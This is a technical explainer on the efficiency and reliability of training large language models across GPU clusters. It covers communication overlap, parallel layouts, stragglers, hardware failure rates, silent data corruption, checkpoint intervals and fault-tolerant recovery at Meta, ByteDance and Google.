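Scaling efficiency compares a large cluster with a smaller one that may itself be inefficient, so it can be near 100% even when the chips are poorly used. Nvidia's test had a scaling efficiency of 98.2% but ran at less than a quarter of the GPUs' FP8 peak.

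### Hiding communication

MegaScale's 1.34-fold speedup over Megatron-LM on 12,288 GPUs came from several techniques. Jiang and colleagues added them one at a time to show what each contributed, but only on 256 GPUs.

| Change | MFU afterwards | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM as the starting point | 47.7% | |
| Attention and feedforward blocks computed in parallel | 52.3% | 4.6 |
| Attention restricted to a window of nearby tokens | 53.3% | 1.0 |
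| Tensor-parallel communication hidden | 55.5% | 2.2 |
| Pipeline communication hidden | 58.0% | 2.5 |
| Data-parallel communication hidden | 59.5% | 1.5 |
| Faster routines for attention and small operations | 61.2% | 1.7 |
| Faster data loading and other fixes | 62.3% | 1.1 |
| Batch three times as large, with a different optimizer | 65.3% | 3.0 |

Hiding communication contributed 6.2 points in total. The engineers hid tensor-parallel exchanges by cutting large multiplications into pieces, so the GPUs could send one piece while computing the next. In the pipeline, they separated sending from receiving, because a GPU that does both together has to wait for the slower one. For data parallelism, they started collecting the first weights while the GPUs were still loading training text.

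The changes to the model added almost as much, 5.6 points, but a team that wants to train a standard model can't use them. Jiang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on more than 100 billion tokens and found that the changes had little effect on its loss, though this was a short test of a small model.

The last row overstates MegaScale's advantage because Megatron-LM also benefits from a larger batch. With the tripled batch, Megatron-LM's MFU on 256 GPUs was 53.0%, so the gap at equal batch size is about 12 points rather than the table's total of 17.6. Jiang and colleagues also write that a batch four times as large removes 87.5% of the pipeline's idle time, but the idle formula gives 75%, since M is four times as large.

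Hiding communication probably helps more on larger clusters. With the batch fixed at 6,144 sequences, MegaScale trained 1.21 times as fast as Megatron-LM on 3,072 GPUs and 1.34 times as fast on 12,288.

### Choosing a layout

Hagemann and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much the division of work among GPUs matters. They tried hundreds of combinations of settings on A100s. The table gives the MFU for LLaMA 65B on 128 GPUs. Every cell uses the same hardware, batch size, micro-batch size and software routines, and no run recomputed whole layers to save memory.

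| Tensor-parallel GPUs | 2 pipeline stages | 4 pipeline stages | 8 pipeline stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | out of memory | 55.3% | 55.1% |
| 4 | 50.3% | 50.6% | 47.3% |
| 8 | 40.6% | 39.2% | 36.0% |

The best layout trains 1.5 times as fast as the worst. Tensor parallelism has the largest effect: going from two-way to eight-way lowers utilization by 16 to 19 percentage points, even though all eight GPUs share a server and its fast links. Finer splitting adds communication and leaves each GPU with smaller matrices, which use its circuits less efficiently. Adding pipeline stages lowers utilization by at most five points.

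Hagemann and colleagues conclude that pipeline parallelism is preferable to tensor parallelism, but they used a batch size that kept pipeline idle time low. With 2,048 sequences per step and at most 16 copies of the model, each pipeline processed at least 128 micro-batches, so idle time was below 3% of useful time. Llama 3's training run had only 16 sequences per copy on its largest cluster. With so few micro-batches, a 16-stage pipeline without interleaving would have been idle almost half the time.

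Memory often limits which layouts are possible. A team that runs out of memory can split the model more finely or repeat the forward pass, and in these tests finer splitting was usually better. With eight-way tensor parallelism and eight pipeline stages, MFU without the fastest normalization routine was 28.8%, and repeating the forward pass for every layer lowered it to 18.4%. The extra arithmetic alone would have lowered it only to about 21.6%. Repeating the forward pass also repeats its tensor-parallel communication, which may explain the rest of the drop.

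Fan and colleagues don't use pipelines. Their method, generalized tensor parallelism, treats several strategies as different ways to split the weights and the data that the chips multiply them by. As in FSDP, a GPU stores only a piece of each weight matrix and collects the rest just before using the matrix. Most FSDP programs collect a whole layer's weights together, so the layer's first multiplication must wait for all of them. Nvidia's program schedules each multiplication separately.

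Whether a GPU can hide the collection depends on how many tokens it multiplies by each matrix. For a matrix with W weights of b bytes each, multiplying by s tokens takes 2sW/F seconds at a speed of F FLOP/s. Collecting the matrix takes about bW/B seconds at a bandwidth of B bytes per second. The size of the matrix cancels out, and the two times are equal when

s = bF / 2B

With 8-bit weights, multiplication at 2,000 TFLOP/s and the 100 GB/s network, the GPU needs about 10,000 tokens. Over NVLink, about 1,100 are enough.

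On the shortened DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the new method was 1.27 to 1.31 times as fast as a tuned pipeline layout on 256 to 1,024 GPUs. It also used 29–48% more memory, because it ran best with two sequences per micro-batch, while the pipeline ran best with one. Its speed advantage on 256 GPUs fell from 26% to 16% when the batch was eight times as large, since a larger batch reduces the pipeline's idle time.

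The gain over other FSDP programs varied more. The method was only 4% faster than PyTorch's version on a shortened DeepSeek-V3 with 256 GPUs, but 55% faster than Nvidia's own earlier version on the shortened DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 1,024 GPUs. On 256 GPUs, Nvidia's earlier version failed to overlap 80% of the time spent collecting weights in the backward pass with computation, compared with 20% for the new method.

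### Why mixtures of experts are harder

Sending tokens to experts and back is slow relative to the computation because a small expert does little arithmetic on each token. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts in a layer. Each token is represented by 7,168 numbers, so sending one copy to an expert and back in BF16 transfers about 29 KB. The expert does about 88 million operations on it in the forward pass. An H100 running at 400 TFLOP/s finishes these in 0.22 microseconds, while the round trip takes 0.57 microseconds at 50 GB/s. Even with perfect overlap, the expert's arithmetic is too short to hide the transfer, though other parts of the layer provide some more computation to overlap with it.

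The ratio of arithmetic to communication depends on the width of each expert, not the width of the model, because a wider token increases data and arithmetic in the same proportion. An expert half as wide does half the arithmetic for the same traffic, so designs with many narrow experts are harder to run efficiently.

Nvidia's measurements fit this estimate. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports the share of DeepSeek-V3's training time that the exchanges took before optimization, with its experts spread over 64 GPUs. The share was 40–60% on H100s, where the exchanges had to cross between servers, and about 20% on GB200s, where all 64 GPUs were in one NVLink group. The GB200 is also faster at arithmetic, which on its own would have made the share larger, so the links made a bigger difference than these figures suggest.

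Software can reduce the traffic on the slow links between servers. The *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) describes how China Telecom's engineers changed the way their chips exchange tokens. The usual method treats every pair of chips alike, whether or not they share a server. The new method first gathers the tokens on each server, discards those not routed to an expert there, and then distributes the rest over the server's internal links. With experts spread over 16 chips, training was about 15% faster.

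Benchmarks can also hide delays that occur in real runs. A router inside the model assigns tokens to experts, and if it sends too many to one expert, the chip holding that expert delays the others. Most of Fan and colleagues' tests forced the router to spread tokens evenly, but their runs on up to 12,288 GPUs did not.

### Stragglers

Every exchange also makes fast workers wait for slow ones. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) estimated the resulting slowdown using data from 3,079 pretraining jobs that ByteDance ran on at least 128 GPUs each between January and May 2024.

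ByteDance's software recorded when each main operation started and ended, by default in a tenth of the training steps. The researchers then simulated each job as if no worker were slow, by giving every computation of the same type the average duration and every data transfer the median duration, while keeping the dependencies between operations. The difference between the simulated times with and without slow workers is the time lost to stragglers. To check the simulator, they slowed down one worker in a real job. Training took 1.16, 1.40 and 2.03 times as long in three tests, and the simulator estimated 1.21, 1.42 and 1.98.

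Stragglers made 42.5% of the jobs at least 10% slower and wasted 10.4% of all GPU-hours in the sample. The worst 10% of jobs lost at least 21% of their GPU-hours, and the worst 1% lost at least 45%. Stragglers make steps longer, so measured MFU already includes these losses.

Broken or badly configured machines were rarely the main cause. They accounted for most of the delay in only 1.7% of the slowed jobs, although those jobs took three times as long as they should have. Lin and colleagues found three more common causes:

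- **Uneven pipeline stages.** In 39.3% of jobs, the last stage caused most of the delay. In one example, computing the vocabulary scores took nine times as long as a normal layer. Moving layers to other stages made that job 9.9% faster, but the last stage's forward pass still took 1.55 times as long as the others'.
- **Texts of different lengths.** This affected 21.4% of the slowed jobs, which took 1.34 times as long as they should have on average. One text of 32,000 tokens needs 32 times as many comparisons in attention as 32 texts of 1,000 tokens, even though both fill a micro-batch of the same size. Redistributing the texts made one job 23.9% faster.
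- **Garbage collection.** Python, the language of the training programs, occasionally pauses to free unused memory. Each pause can last hundreds of milliseconds, and different workers pause at different times, so each one delays the whole job. Making all workers pause together sped up one job by 12.6%.

Most of the 10.4% is therefore lost because the work is divided unevenly. Developers could not recover all of it, because the simulation assumes a perfectly even division, and layers come in whole units. But the true loss at ByteDance may be higher. The sample covers only 56% of the GPU-hours, partly because the researchers excluded jobs that had restarted more than 15 times. Their method also can't detect a slow GPU that delays all the work of its tensor-parallel or context-parallel group.

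Slow communication contributed little to the slowdowns in these jobs. Lin and colleagues attribute this to ByteDance's generous network capacity, and note that FALCON, an earlier study of a cluster shared with other kinds of work, found the opposite. They also found no clear link between a job's size and its slowdown, possibly because engineers watch the largest jobs most closely.

A few slow machines can reduce utilization even in the largest runs. Jiang and colleagues found that about 0.5% of machines were substantially slower than the rest, although tests of single GPUs had shown nothing unusual. Some took about 10% longer to do the same computation, and removing them raised MFU by about 0.7 percentage points.

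A single slow GPU can cause a much larger loss. Li, Fu and colleagues (2025) report in *MALLEUS* that one slow GPU made existing training programs take about twice as long. Engineers usually replace the whole machine, which requires a spare and also removes the healthy GPUs in the old one. Their system, Malleus, instead measures each GPU's speed during training and gives slow ones fewer layers or less data, without stopping the run. In tests with models of up to 110 billion parameters, Malleus was on average 2.6 to 5.3 times as fast as existing programs when some GPUs were slow.

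## How often do large runs break down, and why?

A failed GPU usually stops a training run instead of just delaying it, as a slow GPU does. Over 54 days of training Llama 3 405B on 16,384 GPUs, Meta counted 466 interruptions, or one every 2.8 hours, though effective training time still exceeded 90%. Published failure rates per server vary about threefold between clusters, and nobody has fully explained why.

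### Why one failed chip stops a run

If one chip fails during synchronous training, the exchange of gradients never finishes and the other chips wait. The software can't continue without the failed chip, because it may have held part of the model that other chips need. Communication libraries also usually need a full list of participants at the start and can't change it later (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*). All the chips therefore have to stop, reconnect and reload the last checkpoint.

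More chips mean more frequent stops. If each server fails once every T days on average, independently of the others, then N servers together fail N/T times a day:

expected time between failures = T / N

Each server in the Llama 3 run caused an unexpected interruption only about once every 264 days on average, but the run used 2,048 servers with eight GPUs each, so it was interrupted about every 3.1 hours. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software, gives the example of a cluster with 100,000 GPUs, which can expect its first job failure in less than half an hour even if each network link lasts five years on average.

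*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024) tested this rule using 11 months of data on 4 million jobs from two Meta clusters with 24,000 A100s in total. The rule held well for jobs on 32 to 4,096 GPUs. Smaller jobs were less predictable because some of their failures were related. The paper's figure of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 GPUs doesn't fit. The cluster's failure rate implies about 29 hours, and the paper gives around 10 hours for jobs four times as large.

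Infrastructure failures do most of their damage to large jobs. On the larger of the two clusters, they affected only 0.2% of jobs, but those jobs accounted for 18.7% of total running time.

### Llama 3 405B

Meta had planned 47 of the 466 interruptions, for example to upgrade firmware or change settings. The other 419 were unexpected. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) says that hardware failures occurred every 2.78 hours in this run, but that figure is the average time between all 466 interruptions, including planned ones and those caused by software bugs.

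Meta's table of causes lists 148 of the 419 unexpected interruptions under faulty GPUs. That is 35%, but the table gives 30.1%. The percentage is probably the mistake, because the counts add up to the correct total, the other percentages match their counts, and the printed percentages add up to only 95%. Meta also used the 30.1% to calculate that GPU problems caused 58.7% of unexpected interruptions, whereas the counts give 64%.

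The run lost at most 10% of its 54 days to the 466 interruptions, an average of no more than 17 minutes each, including repeated work. Software handled nearly all of them, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times.

### Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs

Salpekar and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, report on a later training job that used about 32,000 GPUs. The job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, compared with 3.8 for Llama 3. With eight GPUs per server, that is one interruption every 2.6 hours. Effective training time was 95–97%, so each interruption took away about 5 to 8 minutes of training.

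The table compares the causes of unexpected interruptions, with rates per 1,000 servers per day. The later job's rates are its overall rate of 2.3 multiplied by each cause's share, which assumes that Meta's overall rate and its list of causes cover the same period.

| Cause | Llama 3, share | Llama 3, rate | Later job, share | Later job, rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 35.3% | 1.34 | 7.4% | 0.17 |
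| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 17.2% | 0.65 | 22.9% | 0.53 |
| PCIe devices | not listed | not listed | 18.0% | 0.41 |
| Communication timeouts | 1.7% | 0.06 | 9.0% | 0.21 |
| Software bugs | 12.9% | 0.49 | 7.1% | 0.16 |
| Host maintenance | 7.6% | 0.29 | 6.2% | 0.14 |
| Silent data corruption | 1.4% | 0.05 | 5.5%, with other numerical errors | 0.13 |
| Network switches and cables | 8.4% | 0.32 | 5.3% | 0.12 |
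| All others | 15.5% | 0.59 | 18.7% | 0.43 |
| Total | 419 events | 3.79 | 678 events | 2.30 |

Memory became the leading cause even though its failure rate fell slightly, because faulty GPUs became about eight times rarer. That drop accounts for nearly four-fifths of the fall in the total failure rate. Meta credits earlier work on specific kinds of failure and its practice of quickly removing GPUs that malfunction.

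Failures of PCIe devices, the components that plug into a server's internal data connections, became more common. Some came from a firmware bug that stopped solid-state drives from accepting new data. Others involved GPUs that reported errors on their PCIe connections.

Categories like these are partly guesswork because the same symptom can have different causes. Kokolis and colleagues point out, for example, that a GPU reporting a communication timeout may be healthy, while another GPU never joined the exchange because it was stuck loading data. Wan and colleagues looked for the causes of three common symptoms in a month of ByteDance's jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs. Infrastructure caused 21 of 26 hangs, but users' code caused 41 of 62 illegal memory accesses.

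Engineers also stop runs on purpose. Over three months, restarts to change code or data made up 17% of recorded incidents across all of ByteDance's training jobs. One job on about 1,000 GPUs started 28 times in 10 days, partly because engineers kept adjusting the training method.

### Comparing failure rates

Meta's earlier training of OPT-175B, a 2022 language model, went much worse than that of Llama 3. A survey cited in *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovery from hardware failures, reports that dealing with failures took 56% of the actual training time. If this means 56% of elapsed time, the run made progress at most 44% of the time. If it means 56 hours spent on failures for every 100 hours of progress, the run made progress 64% of the time. The number of failures isn't given, so OPT-175B can't be included in a comparison of failure rates.

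Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) adds a record from a small, recent cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs. Lablup, a South Korean company, supplied the software that ran training jobs on the cluster in 2025. The table converts each record to failures per 1,000 eight-GPU servers per day and scales that rate to 100,000 GPUs.

| Job or cluster | GPUs | Failures per 1,000 servers per day | Time between failures at 100,000 GPUs |
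|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 3.8 | 30 minutes |
| Meta's later job | about 32,000 | 2.3 | 50 minutes |
| Meta's larger research cluster | 16,000 | 6.5 | 18 minutes |
| Meta's smaller research cluster | 8,000 | 2.3 | 49 minutes |
| Lablup's B200 cluster | 504 | 4.9 | 23 minutes |

These rates don't all count the same events. The research-cluster figures cover infrastructure failures in jobs on more than 128 GPUs, while the Llama 3 figure also includes software bugs. Lablup's rate of 4.9 comes from 17 recorded failures on 63 servers in 55 days. Its training logs show 23 abnormal endings in 1,294 hours on 60 servers. That would give a rate of 7.1, but operators ended some of those sessions themselves.

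Meta's own figure for 100,000 GPUs is one failure every 18 minutes. That is 6.4 failures per 1,000 servers per day, nearly three times the rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU job. Salpekar and colleagues don't explain the difference. In their introduction, they call the 18-minute figure an estimate from Meta's studies, but they later say it comes from production data.

If the 18-minute figure is an estimate, Meta may have used the failure rate from its larger research cluster, 6.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day. At that rate, a cluster with 98,304 GPUs, the number used in the paper's test, would have a failure every 18.0 minutes. The match could be a coincidence, and neither paper makes the connection. If Meta measured the 18 minutes, its servers failed much more often in the 98,304-GPU cluster than in the 32,000-GPU job. The 98,304-GPU cluster spanned four buildings, and its longer network paths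 may have added failures, but Meta doesn't say so.

A 10-minute recovery from each failure takes up a fifth of a run's time if failures come every 50 minutes, but more than half if they come every 18 minutes.

A threefold difference in failure rates isn't unusual, even within one cluster. On Meta's larger research cluster, the 30-day average ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day within a year. A driver bug caused many of the failures in late 2023, and a few servers with bad network links caused a spike the following summer. New health checks also raised the measured rate by revealing problems that nobody had been counting.

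An average can also hide a few very unreliable servers. Kokolis and colleagues identified 24 "lemon" servers that made up 1.2% of the larger cluster but affected 13% of its daily jobs. Removing such servers from both clusters cut the share of large jobs that failed from 14% to 4%. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of all server exclusions from large jobs. Operators made many of these exclusions deliberately because they suspected poor performance.

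### The anatomy of an interruption

Engineers or their software must notice a failure, find the faulty machine, replace it and restart the program. The run then repeats the steps it lost.

ByteDance detects a failure in about a minute if it produces an error message. A hang produces no error message, so the job may sit idle until the communication library times out after 30 or 60 minutes. Meta's monitoring software avoids this wait by collecting data from every GPU every 5 to 20 seconds and identifying which GPU the others are waiting for.

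**Diagnosis** takes ByteDance another 2 to 15 minutes when a failure has clear symptoms. Hangs can take much longer, and engineers needed more than an hour and a half to diagnose one by hand. Meta tested its monitoring software by deliberately causing about 1,500 hangs. The software identified the faulty server in 97.8% of them and narrowed the rest down to a few candidates.

Replacing a failed server can take Meta up to five minutes if the job gives back all its GPUs and requests a new set. Keeping a few spare servers ready makes this much faster.

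Restarting involves loading the software and the checkpoint and reconnecting the GPUs. In Meta's tests, reconnecting took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first training step can then take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds, because the software has to compile code and prepare the training data. Small clusters can also restart slowly. Lablup's took 33 minutes on average to load checkpoints and data for 480 GPUs, while using only about a fifth of the storage system's maximum read speed.

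**Repeated work** depends on when the run last saved a checkpoint. If failures come at random times, a run loses on average half the interval between checkpoints per failure. Lablup's cluster saved a checkpoint about every 2.2 hours for most of the training and lost 0.98 hours per abnormal ending, close to the expected 1.1 hours.

An hour of lost work is far more than the 5 to 8 minutes that Meta lost to an entire interruption, but it came to less than 2% of training time on Lablup's cluster, where runs ended abnormally only once every 56 hours. In Meta's job, which was interrupted every 2.6 hours, losing an hour of work each time would take up more than a third of the run.

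Waiting for staff can be the slowest part of a recovery. In the Lablup data, the median downtime was 3.3 hours when staff restarted training and 1.9 hours when software did, though the second figure comes from only four cases. The longest manual recovery took 53 hours, and failures at night or on weekends often waited for someone to respond. Automatic restarts failed in 8 of 12 attempts, mostly because of software or network problems that a restart couldn't fix.

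### Silent data corruption

Some faulty chips keep running but return wrong numbers without raising an error, a failure engineers call silent data corruption. Jouppi and colleagues attribute it to small defects that escape factory tests or appear as a chip ages. The errors may occur only at certain temperatures or voltages, or with particular data.

When copies of a model share gradients, an error in one copy spreads to all of them. If a run averages gradients from 128 copies, a small error in one copy's gradient is divided by 128. But a hardware fault can also produce an enormous number or a NaN ("not a number", the code for an undefined result). Any sum that includes a NaN is itself a NaN, so a single one can ruin the update for every copy in one step. All the copies then hold the same bad weights, and comparing them no longer shows where the error started.

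Published counts of data corruption include only the cases that someone noticed. Meta attributed six interruptions to corruption during the 54 days of Llama 3 training, or one every nine days. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training Gemini. Meta's 32,000-GPU job had 678 interruptions, 37 of them from corruption and other numerical errors. The job's overall interruption rate implies that it ran for about 10 weeks, so numerical problems stopped it roughly every two days. All 37 of these interruptions came from seven servers, about five each.

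To see what corruption does to a model, Ma and colleagues obtained 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They trained the same model on each faulty server and on a healthy one, using software that makes healthy servers produce bit-for-bit identical results, so any difference had to come from the faulty hardware.

The effects were usually small. On the worst server, the error in the gradient was at most 5.1% of the gradient's size. When the team trained models from scratch, the loss was almost the same on faulty and healthy servers, but the weights drifted apart. The drift was similarly fast on most of the faulty servers, even though some made far more errors than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that the errors mainly push training onto a different path and the training process itself then amplifies the difference.

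Hardware faults that change the course of training don't always make the model less accurate. When the team fine-tuned an existing model to answer multiple-choice questions, most of the faulty servers produced models about as accurate as the healthy server's, and their answers differed no more than if the training data had been shuffled differently. But on one faulty server, the loss jumped near the end of training, and the model's accuracy on one set of questions was zero, compared with 91% for the healthy server's model.

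These experiments ran each model entirely on one faulty server, so no healthy copies diluted the errors. But they were short, used small models, and included only servers whose faults the provider's tests could detect. They don't show how often corruption harms a frontier model.

Finding the faulty machine can take days. In one case at Meta, 32 neighboring parameters out of 2 trillion jumped by more than 10 million, and engineers could look up which server had stored them and test it. When there is no such clue, Meta runs the same short training job several times on individual servers, with settings that should make every result identical, and looks for a server whose results differ.

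ByteDance can search a large job for a faulty machine in two rounds by replaying a smaller version of the job on groups of machines. Wan and colleagues give an example with 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23. The first round divides them into six groups of four consecutive machines, and the replay fails in the group with machines 12 to 15. The second round groups every sixth machine together, and the replay fails in the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19. Machine 13 is the suspect because it is the only one in both groups. The method works if only one machine is faulty and the error recurs during the replay, which isn't guaranteed. ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the machines behind an intermittent error.

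Other researchers try to catch corruption during training:

- Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, look for suspicious weight updates and repeat the latest step when they find one. This limited the damage in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters.
- Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, deliberately introduced errors and found that those in attention's comparison of tokens had the most lasting effects in the forward pass. They repeat that part of the calculation and monitor or rescale other values. Their protection adds 1.65–6.76% to the running time of two small models.

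Slowing every step by that much could make Meta's 32,000-GPU job lose as much time as all its interruptions combined, which took 3–5% of its time. Google has instead built checks into its Ironwood chip. The chip's vector unit, which handles operations other than matrix multiplication, repeats a random sample of its calculations when it would otherwise be idle. Jouppi and colleagues report that this doesn't slow training and has found defective chips that every other test missed. Google tests the matrix circuits with fixed patterns before the chips enter service and again during operation, but not continuously.

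## What do checkpoints and restarts cost, and how can a run continue through failures?

A checkpoint limits how much work is lost in a failure, but saving one usually stalls training. The best interval between checkpoints depends on how long the stall lasts and how often the run fails. On 16,000 GPUs, checkpointing at a well-chosen interval takes a few percent of a run's time. On 100,000 GPUs, restarting after each failure can take far more time than checkpointing, so Google and Meta have built systems that keep training while the failed part of the cluster recovers.

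### How often to save

Suppose that each checkpoint stalls training for d seconds, that the run fails every M seconds on average, and that it saves a checkpoint every T seconds. Between two failures it saves M/T checkpoints, which cost Md/T seconds of stalls. Each failure also costs half an interval of repeated work on average, or T/2 seconds. Restarting takes another R seconds:

time lost per failure = Md/T + T/2 + R

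A longer interval shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The total is smallest when its derivative with respect to T, which is −Md/T² + 1/2, equals zero. Solving for T gives

T = √(2dM)

This is the Young-Daly rule. J. W. Young published it in 1974 in *A first order approximation to the optimum checkpoint interval*, and Daly refined it in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (2006). The derivation above follows *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024). At the best interval, stalls and repeated work take equal time, and together they take up a fraction √(2d/M) of the run.

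For example, if each checkpoint stalls training for 30 seconds and a failure occurs every three hours, which is close to the rate in the Llama 3 run, the best interval between checkpoints is √(2 × 30 × 10,800) = 805 seconds, or about 13 minutes. Stalls and repeated work each take 3.7% of the time, for a total loss of about 7.5%, plus restart time.

Only the time that training is stalled counts as d, and it can be much shorter than the time the save takes. The GPUs can copy their state to the host computers' memory and resume training while the hosts write the copy to storage. Saxena and colleagues write that on large systems the whole save takes several minutes but typically stalls training for only seconds. With a stall of 2 seconds, the best interval in the example is 3.5 minutes and the loss is about 2%.

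The table applies the rule to three failure rates. The last two are the competing estimates for 100,000 GPUs, one based on the failure rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU job and the other made by Meta itself.

| Time between failures | Loss with a 30-second stall | Loss with a 2-second stall | Added by a 10-minute restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 7.5% (save every 13 min) | 1.9% (every 3.5 min) | 5.6% |
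| 50 minutes | 14% (every 7 min) | 3.7% (every 1.8 min) | 20% |
| 18 minutes | 24% (every 4 min) | 6.1% (every 1.1 min) | 56% |

Saving in the background keeps the checkpoint loss small even on the largest clusters, but it does nothing about restarts.

Engineers don't need to find the best checkpoint interval exactly. Saving half or twice as often as the rule prescribes raises the loss by a quarter, from 7.5% to 9.3% in the example. A threefold error in the assumed failure rate raises the loss by only about 15%.

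Storage can be a tighter constraint. If writing a checkpoint takes several minutes, a run can't easily start a new one every 3.5 minutes. A failure during the write also sends the run back to the previous checkpoint. Wan and colleagues give 30 minutes as an example of an interval developers use when saving to remote storage. At that interval, with a failure every three hours, repeated work alone would take 8% of the time.

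### Where the rule breaks down

The rule assumes that stalls and restarts are short compared with the time between failures, and that two failures rarely fall within one checkpoint interval. *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (Aupy, Robert and colleagues, 2013) suggests keeping the interval, the stall and the restart each below 27% of the time between failures. Two failures then fall within the same interval at most 3% of the time. A cluster that fails every 18 minutes and takes 10 minutes to restart is far over this limit.

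Daly tested the simple model against simulations of a job with 500 hours of computation, 5-minute checkpoints and 10-minute restarts. With a failure every 24 hours, the model predicted both the best checkpoint interval and the total running time well. With a failure every 6 hours, the predicted running time began to diverge from the simulations, though the interval was still reasonable. With a failure every 15 minutes, the model failed entirely. Daly's fuller formula, which allows for failures during restarts, matches the simulations even at that rate. It predicts that the job would take five times as long as it would without failures, while the simple model predicts about three times.

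Researchers also disagree about whether the restart time, R, should affect the checkpoint interval. Daly's simple version adds R to M under the square root, Aupy and colleagues subtract it, and it drops out of Daly's fuller version. In the three-hour example with a 10-minute restart, the choice of formula changes the interval by no more than a minute.

Errors that go unnoticed for a while are a bigger complication, because the latest checkpoints may already contain them. Saxena and colleagues conclude that the interval should be at least as long as the delay in detecting an error. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) concludes that Young's formula stays valid whatever the delay. The second conclusion looks right, because a run that detects an error late loses the work done during the delay plus, on average, half an interval of work from before the error,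 and changing the interval affects only the second part. Saxena and colleagues differ because their formula rounds the delay down to a whole number of intervals, so a delay shorter than one interval appears to add no lost work. Either way, a run has to keep several old checkpoints so that it can return to one from before the error.

### Checkpoints in memory and spare machines

ByteDance's training system, ByteRobust, avoids slow remote storage by keeping checkpoints in the memory and on the local disks of the training machines. In every step, each GPU copies its part of the weights and optimizer state to its host's memory. It also sends a copy to a partner machine when the network would otherwise be idle. The partner belongs to different tensor-, pipeline- and data-parallel groups, because ByteRobust sometimes removes a whole group when it can't identify the faulty machine.

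Wan and colleagues tested this on up to 16,384 of Nvidia's L20 GPUs. When they saved after every step, each save stalled training for at most 0.04 seconds, and training slowed by less than 0.9%. Megatron-LM's ordinary method stalled training for 7 to 13 seconds per save, and using it after every step cut training speed by about 60%. These figures imply that a normal step took between 4 and 10 seconds, which leaves a lot of time to copy the data while training continues, though a run with shorter steps would have less.

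Saving every step is more often than the Young-Daly rule requires. In the largest test, each save added about 0.09 seconds. With a failure every three hours, the best interval would be about 43 seconds, or every fourth or fifth step. Saving every step instead uses only about half a percent more of the run's time. The main requirement is host memory, and these machines had 2 terabytes each.

To shorten restarts, ByteRobust keeps a few spare machines that have already passed their health checks and loaded the software. Wan and colleagues size this pool to cover simultaneous failures in 99% of cases. That takes two spares for 128 machines and four for 1,024, so the spares fall from 1.6% of the cluster to 0.4% as the cluster grows. In tests that deliberately removed machines, restarting with spares was up to 10.9 times as fast as stopping the job and requesting all its machines again.

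The pool of spare machines is sized on the assumption that machines fail one at a time, but a broken switch can disconnect 32 at once. Removing a whole pipeline group from a 9,600-GPU job also takes out about eight machines, of which usually only one or two are faulty. If there aren't enough spares, the job has to wait for the normal scheduler to supply the rest.

ByteDance used this system to train a dense model with over 70 billion parameters on 9,600 GPUs for three months. Effective training time was up to 97% of the total, though this share fell slightly later in the run, when new code for long texts caused several failures. Wan and colleagues list 175 incidents for this job, or about one every 12 hours. At 97%, each incident would have taken up a little over 20 minutes on average. A one-month run of a mixture-of-experts model had a lower share of effective training time, partly because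 its custom code needed more rollbacks and manual restarts.

Quick restarts also let engineers install faster code during a run. On 16,384 GPUs, ByteRobust could change the code and resume in about 65 seconds, compared with nearly 13 minutes for a full restart. These updates helped raise MFU 1.25-fold during the dense run and 1.58-fold during the mixture-of-experts run. These gains far outweigh the few percent of time lost to restarts.

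### Training on with fewer chips

Google similarly reported, in its 2023 paper on the first Gemini models, that effective training time on the largest job rose from 85% to 97% after it began keeping redundant copies of the model's state in memory. After a failure, the system could recover from an intact copy instead of reading a checkpoint from storage.

The whole job still had to stop and wait for healthy machines. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a way to avoid most of that wait. Google trained these models on several pods of 8,960 TPU v5p chips. When part of a pod fails, the system drops the affected slice (a block of chips) and continues with the others. Each interruption lasts tens of seconds instead of 10 minutes or more, and training then runs at about 97% of full speed until the slice returns.

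Hardware failures interrupted this run several times an hour. At four interruptions an hour, waiting 10 minutes after each one would take up 40 minutes of every hour, while reconfiguring in 30 seconds would take up 2 minutes.

The chips spent 93.4% of the run's time computing. The rest was split about evenly between reconfigurations and rare cases in which the method failed. Around 4.5% of the computed steps were replays or rollbacks that Google attributes to debugging the model, so effective training took up about 89% of the run's time.

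The same run used a low-overhead check for silent data corruption. When a step looked suspicious, the system immediately repeated it and compared results chip by chip. It replayed about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those replays revealed real hardware errors. Google reports that this check identified faulty chips within minutes, whereas finding them in earlier large runs could take many hours.

### Meta's method for 100,000 GPUs

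Meta has developed a similar approach for GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues tested it on 98,304 H100s, divided into 12 replicas of 8,192. Each replica held a complete copy of a dense model with several trillion parameters. GPUs within a replica depend on each other throughout a step, but the replicas only have to exchange gradients. Meta therefore needed to make just that one exchange tolerate a missing member. Recovery works as follows:

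1. A GPU fails, and its counterparts in the other replicas wait for its gradients. After 60 seconds, about the length of three normal steps, they give up.
2. Each surviving replica checks whether all its GPUs had already finished the exchange. If they had, it updates its weights and moves on. Otherwise it discards the gradients and repeats the step.
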